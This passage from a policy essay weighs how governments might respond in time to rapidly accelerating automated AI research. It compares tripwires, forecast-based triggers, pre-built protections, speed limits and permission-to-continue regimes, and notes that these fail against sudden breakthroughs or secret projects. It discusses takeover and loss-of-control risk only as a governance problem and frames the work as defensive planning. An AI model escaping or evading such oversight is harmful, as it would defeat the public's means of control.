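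This makes the most extreme curves less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a useful warning, since the steady rate could still be far too fast for a 16-month response. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an older estimate that also covers hardware, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it. He gave a 10 percent chance of less than 3 months, 25 percent of less than a year, and 50 percent of less than three years. On those odds, a 16-month response would come too late at least a quarter of the time, even if it began at the start of that period.

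### Ways to gain time

A planner can start the response earlier, make it faster, or slow down the takeoff. In the original example, the plan could handle a doubling time of 5.3 months or more. With some invented improvements, it could handle these:

| Remedy | Change to the example | Shortest doubling time the plan can handle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tripwire | Tripwire at 1.25 times normal speed | 4.4 months | More false alarms |
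| Trigger based on a forecast | Response starts 6 months before research reaches the tripwire | 3.3 months, if the forecast is right | Action on forecasts that prove wrong |
| Protections built in advance | Carrying out the response takes 1 month instead of 12 | 1.7 months | Spending on protections that nobody may need |
| Speed limit | Research speed may double only every 5.3 months | Any, if the limit holds | Slower progress on useful technology |
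| Permission to continue | Work stops unless the developer shows it is safe | Any, if reviewers judge correctly | Delays to harmless work |

An earlier tripwire, at 1.25, gains surprisingly little time because going from 1.25 to 2 takes less than one doubling. It also requires very precise measurements, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied too much with METR's assumptions to settle whether research had passed 1.25.

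**Forecasts** can provide more time, but they change quickly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A government that had promised to start building its protections two years before the median date would have had almost two years before it had to start in December, but only a few months by the spring.

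The forecasts also depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. One of the December model's 33 parameters controls whether the growth of AI's time horizon speeds up. Changing it alone could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's own model has only 8 parameters, which makes it easier to understand but not necessarily more accurate.

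A government could act when the chance of danger within its lead time passes, say, 10 percent, rather than rely on a single date. This rule is better because it accounts for uncertainty. But with forecasts as uncertain as these, the chance may already be above 10 percent, in which case the government should start now.

In the example, building protections in advance helps most because carrying out the response takes 12 of the 16 months. If the government also used continuous monitoring to detect the acceleration in two weeks, and gave an official the authority to respond within another week, the whole process would take less than two months. That would be fast enough even if research speed doubled every month. Toner and colleagues recommend "break-glass plans" for this kind of emergency, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular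 AI research workloads.

The government pays for these preparations even if takeoff is slow, as with the standby plan in the earlier decision table. It may also prepare for the wrong thing. A system that detects stolen model weights won't help if the danger comes from an AI the company itself is running. And an official who can stop research within a week could use that power for political reasons or by mistake.

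Speed limits, by contrast, lengthen the warning. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, but enforcing such a limit requires fast measurements. If research speed doubles every month and inspectors take three months to measure it, a company could reach eight times the allowed speed before they noticed.

A compulsory waiting period between models, like the one in Anthropic's case, is easier to enforce because inspectors only need to know when a company starts using a new model. It sets a minimum for Ord's generation time. But Ord shows that capability can grow extremely fast even when every loop takes the same amount of time. If each model squared the speed of research, that speed could still go from 2 to 4 to 16 in six months with three-month waits. A speed limit therefore has to restrict the size of each step as well as the time between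 steps.

Speed limits are hard to maintain if foreign competitors don't accept them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. A published limit that applied equally to every developer, with an independent body to enforce it, would reduce the risk of such favouritism.

The last remedy is to reverse the default, so that developers may continue only if they show that doing so is safe. Suppose the industry builds 20 new models a year, and tests clear 13 of them, show that 1 is dangerous, and leave 6 in doubt. The 6 doubtful models go ahead under the present default but would wait under the reversed one. The government then wouldn't have to detect a danger and organise a response in time, because work on them would already have stopped.

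If only one of the six models is dangerous, the other five are delayed unnecessarily. A strict standard could also halt development permanently, because nobody knows how to prove that a very capable AI is safe. Under a loose standard, reviewers might approve almost everything, especially if a company tells them that its rivals are about to overtake it. A compromise is to require permission only for the riskiest work, such as letting AI agents help train more capable models, and to make each permission expire after a few months. Developers could then continue most of their work without permission, but they would have to reapply for the riskiest work as the technology changed.

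### What none of these remedies covers

A single breakthrough could take research from below the tripwire to past the point of danger. In reply to Yudkowsky's essay, one reader compared waiting for such a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so nobody can see the breakthrough getting closer. If there is one roll a month, there is a 56 percent chance that the breakthrough comes during a 16-month response. Protections built in advance might still help, but only against dangers that somebody had foreseen. Reviewers could refuse permission to train the new model, but they would have little evidence to justify refusing, because the previous model would have looked harmless.

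The remedies also do little about a project that ignores them. A foreign government could automate AI research in secret, and a company could do the same if inspectors didn't know about some of its computing power. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about automation at foreign companies. That could give them an earlier warning, but it wouldn't give them a way to stop the project.

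Nobody knows at what research speed the danger begins. The government in the example chose 16 times normal speed, but no experiment could safely confirm this. If the danger begins at 3 times and research speed doubles every six months, a tripwire at 2 times normal speed gives three and a half months of warning, and the government would still be deciding what to do when the danger arrived.
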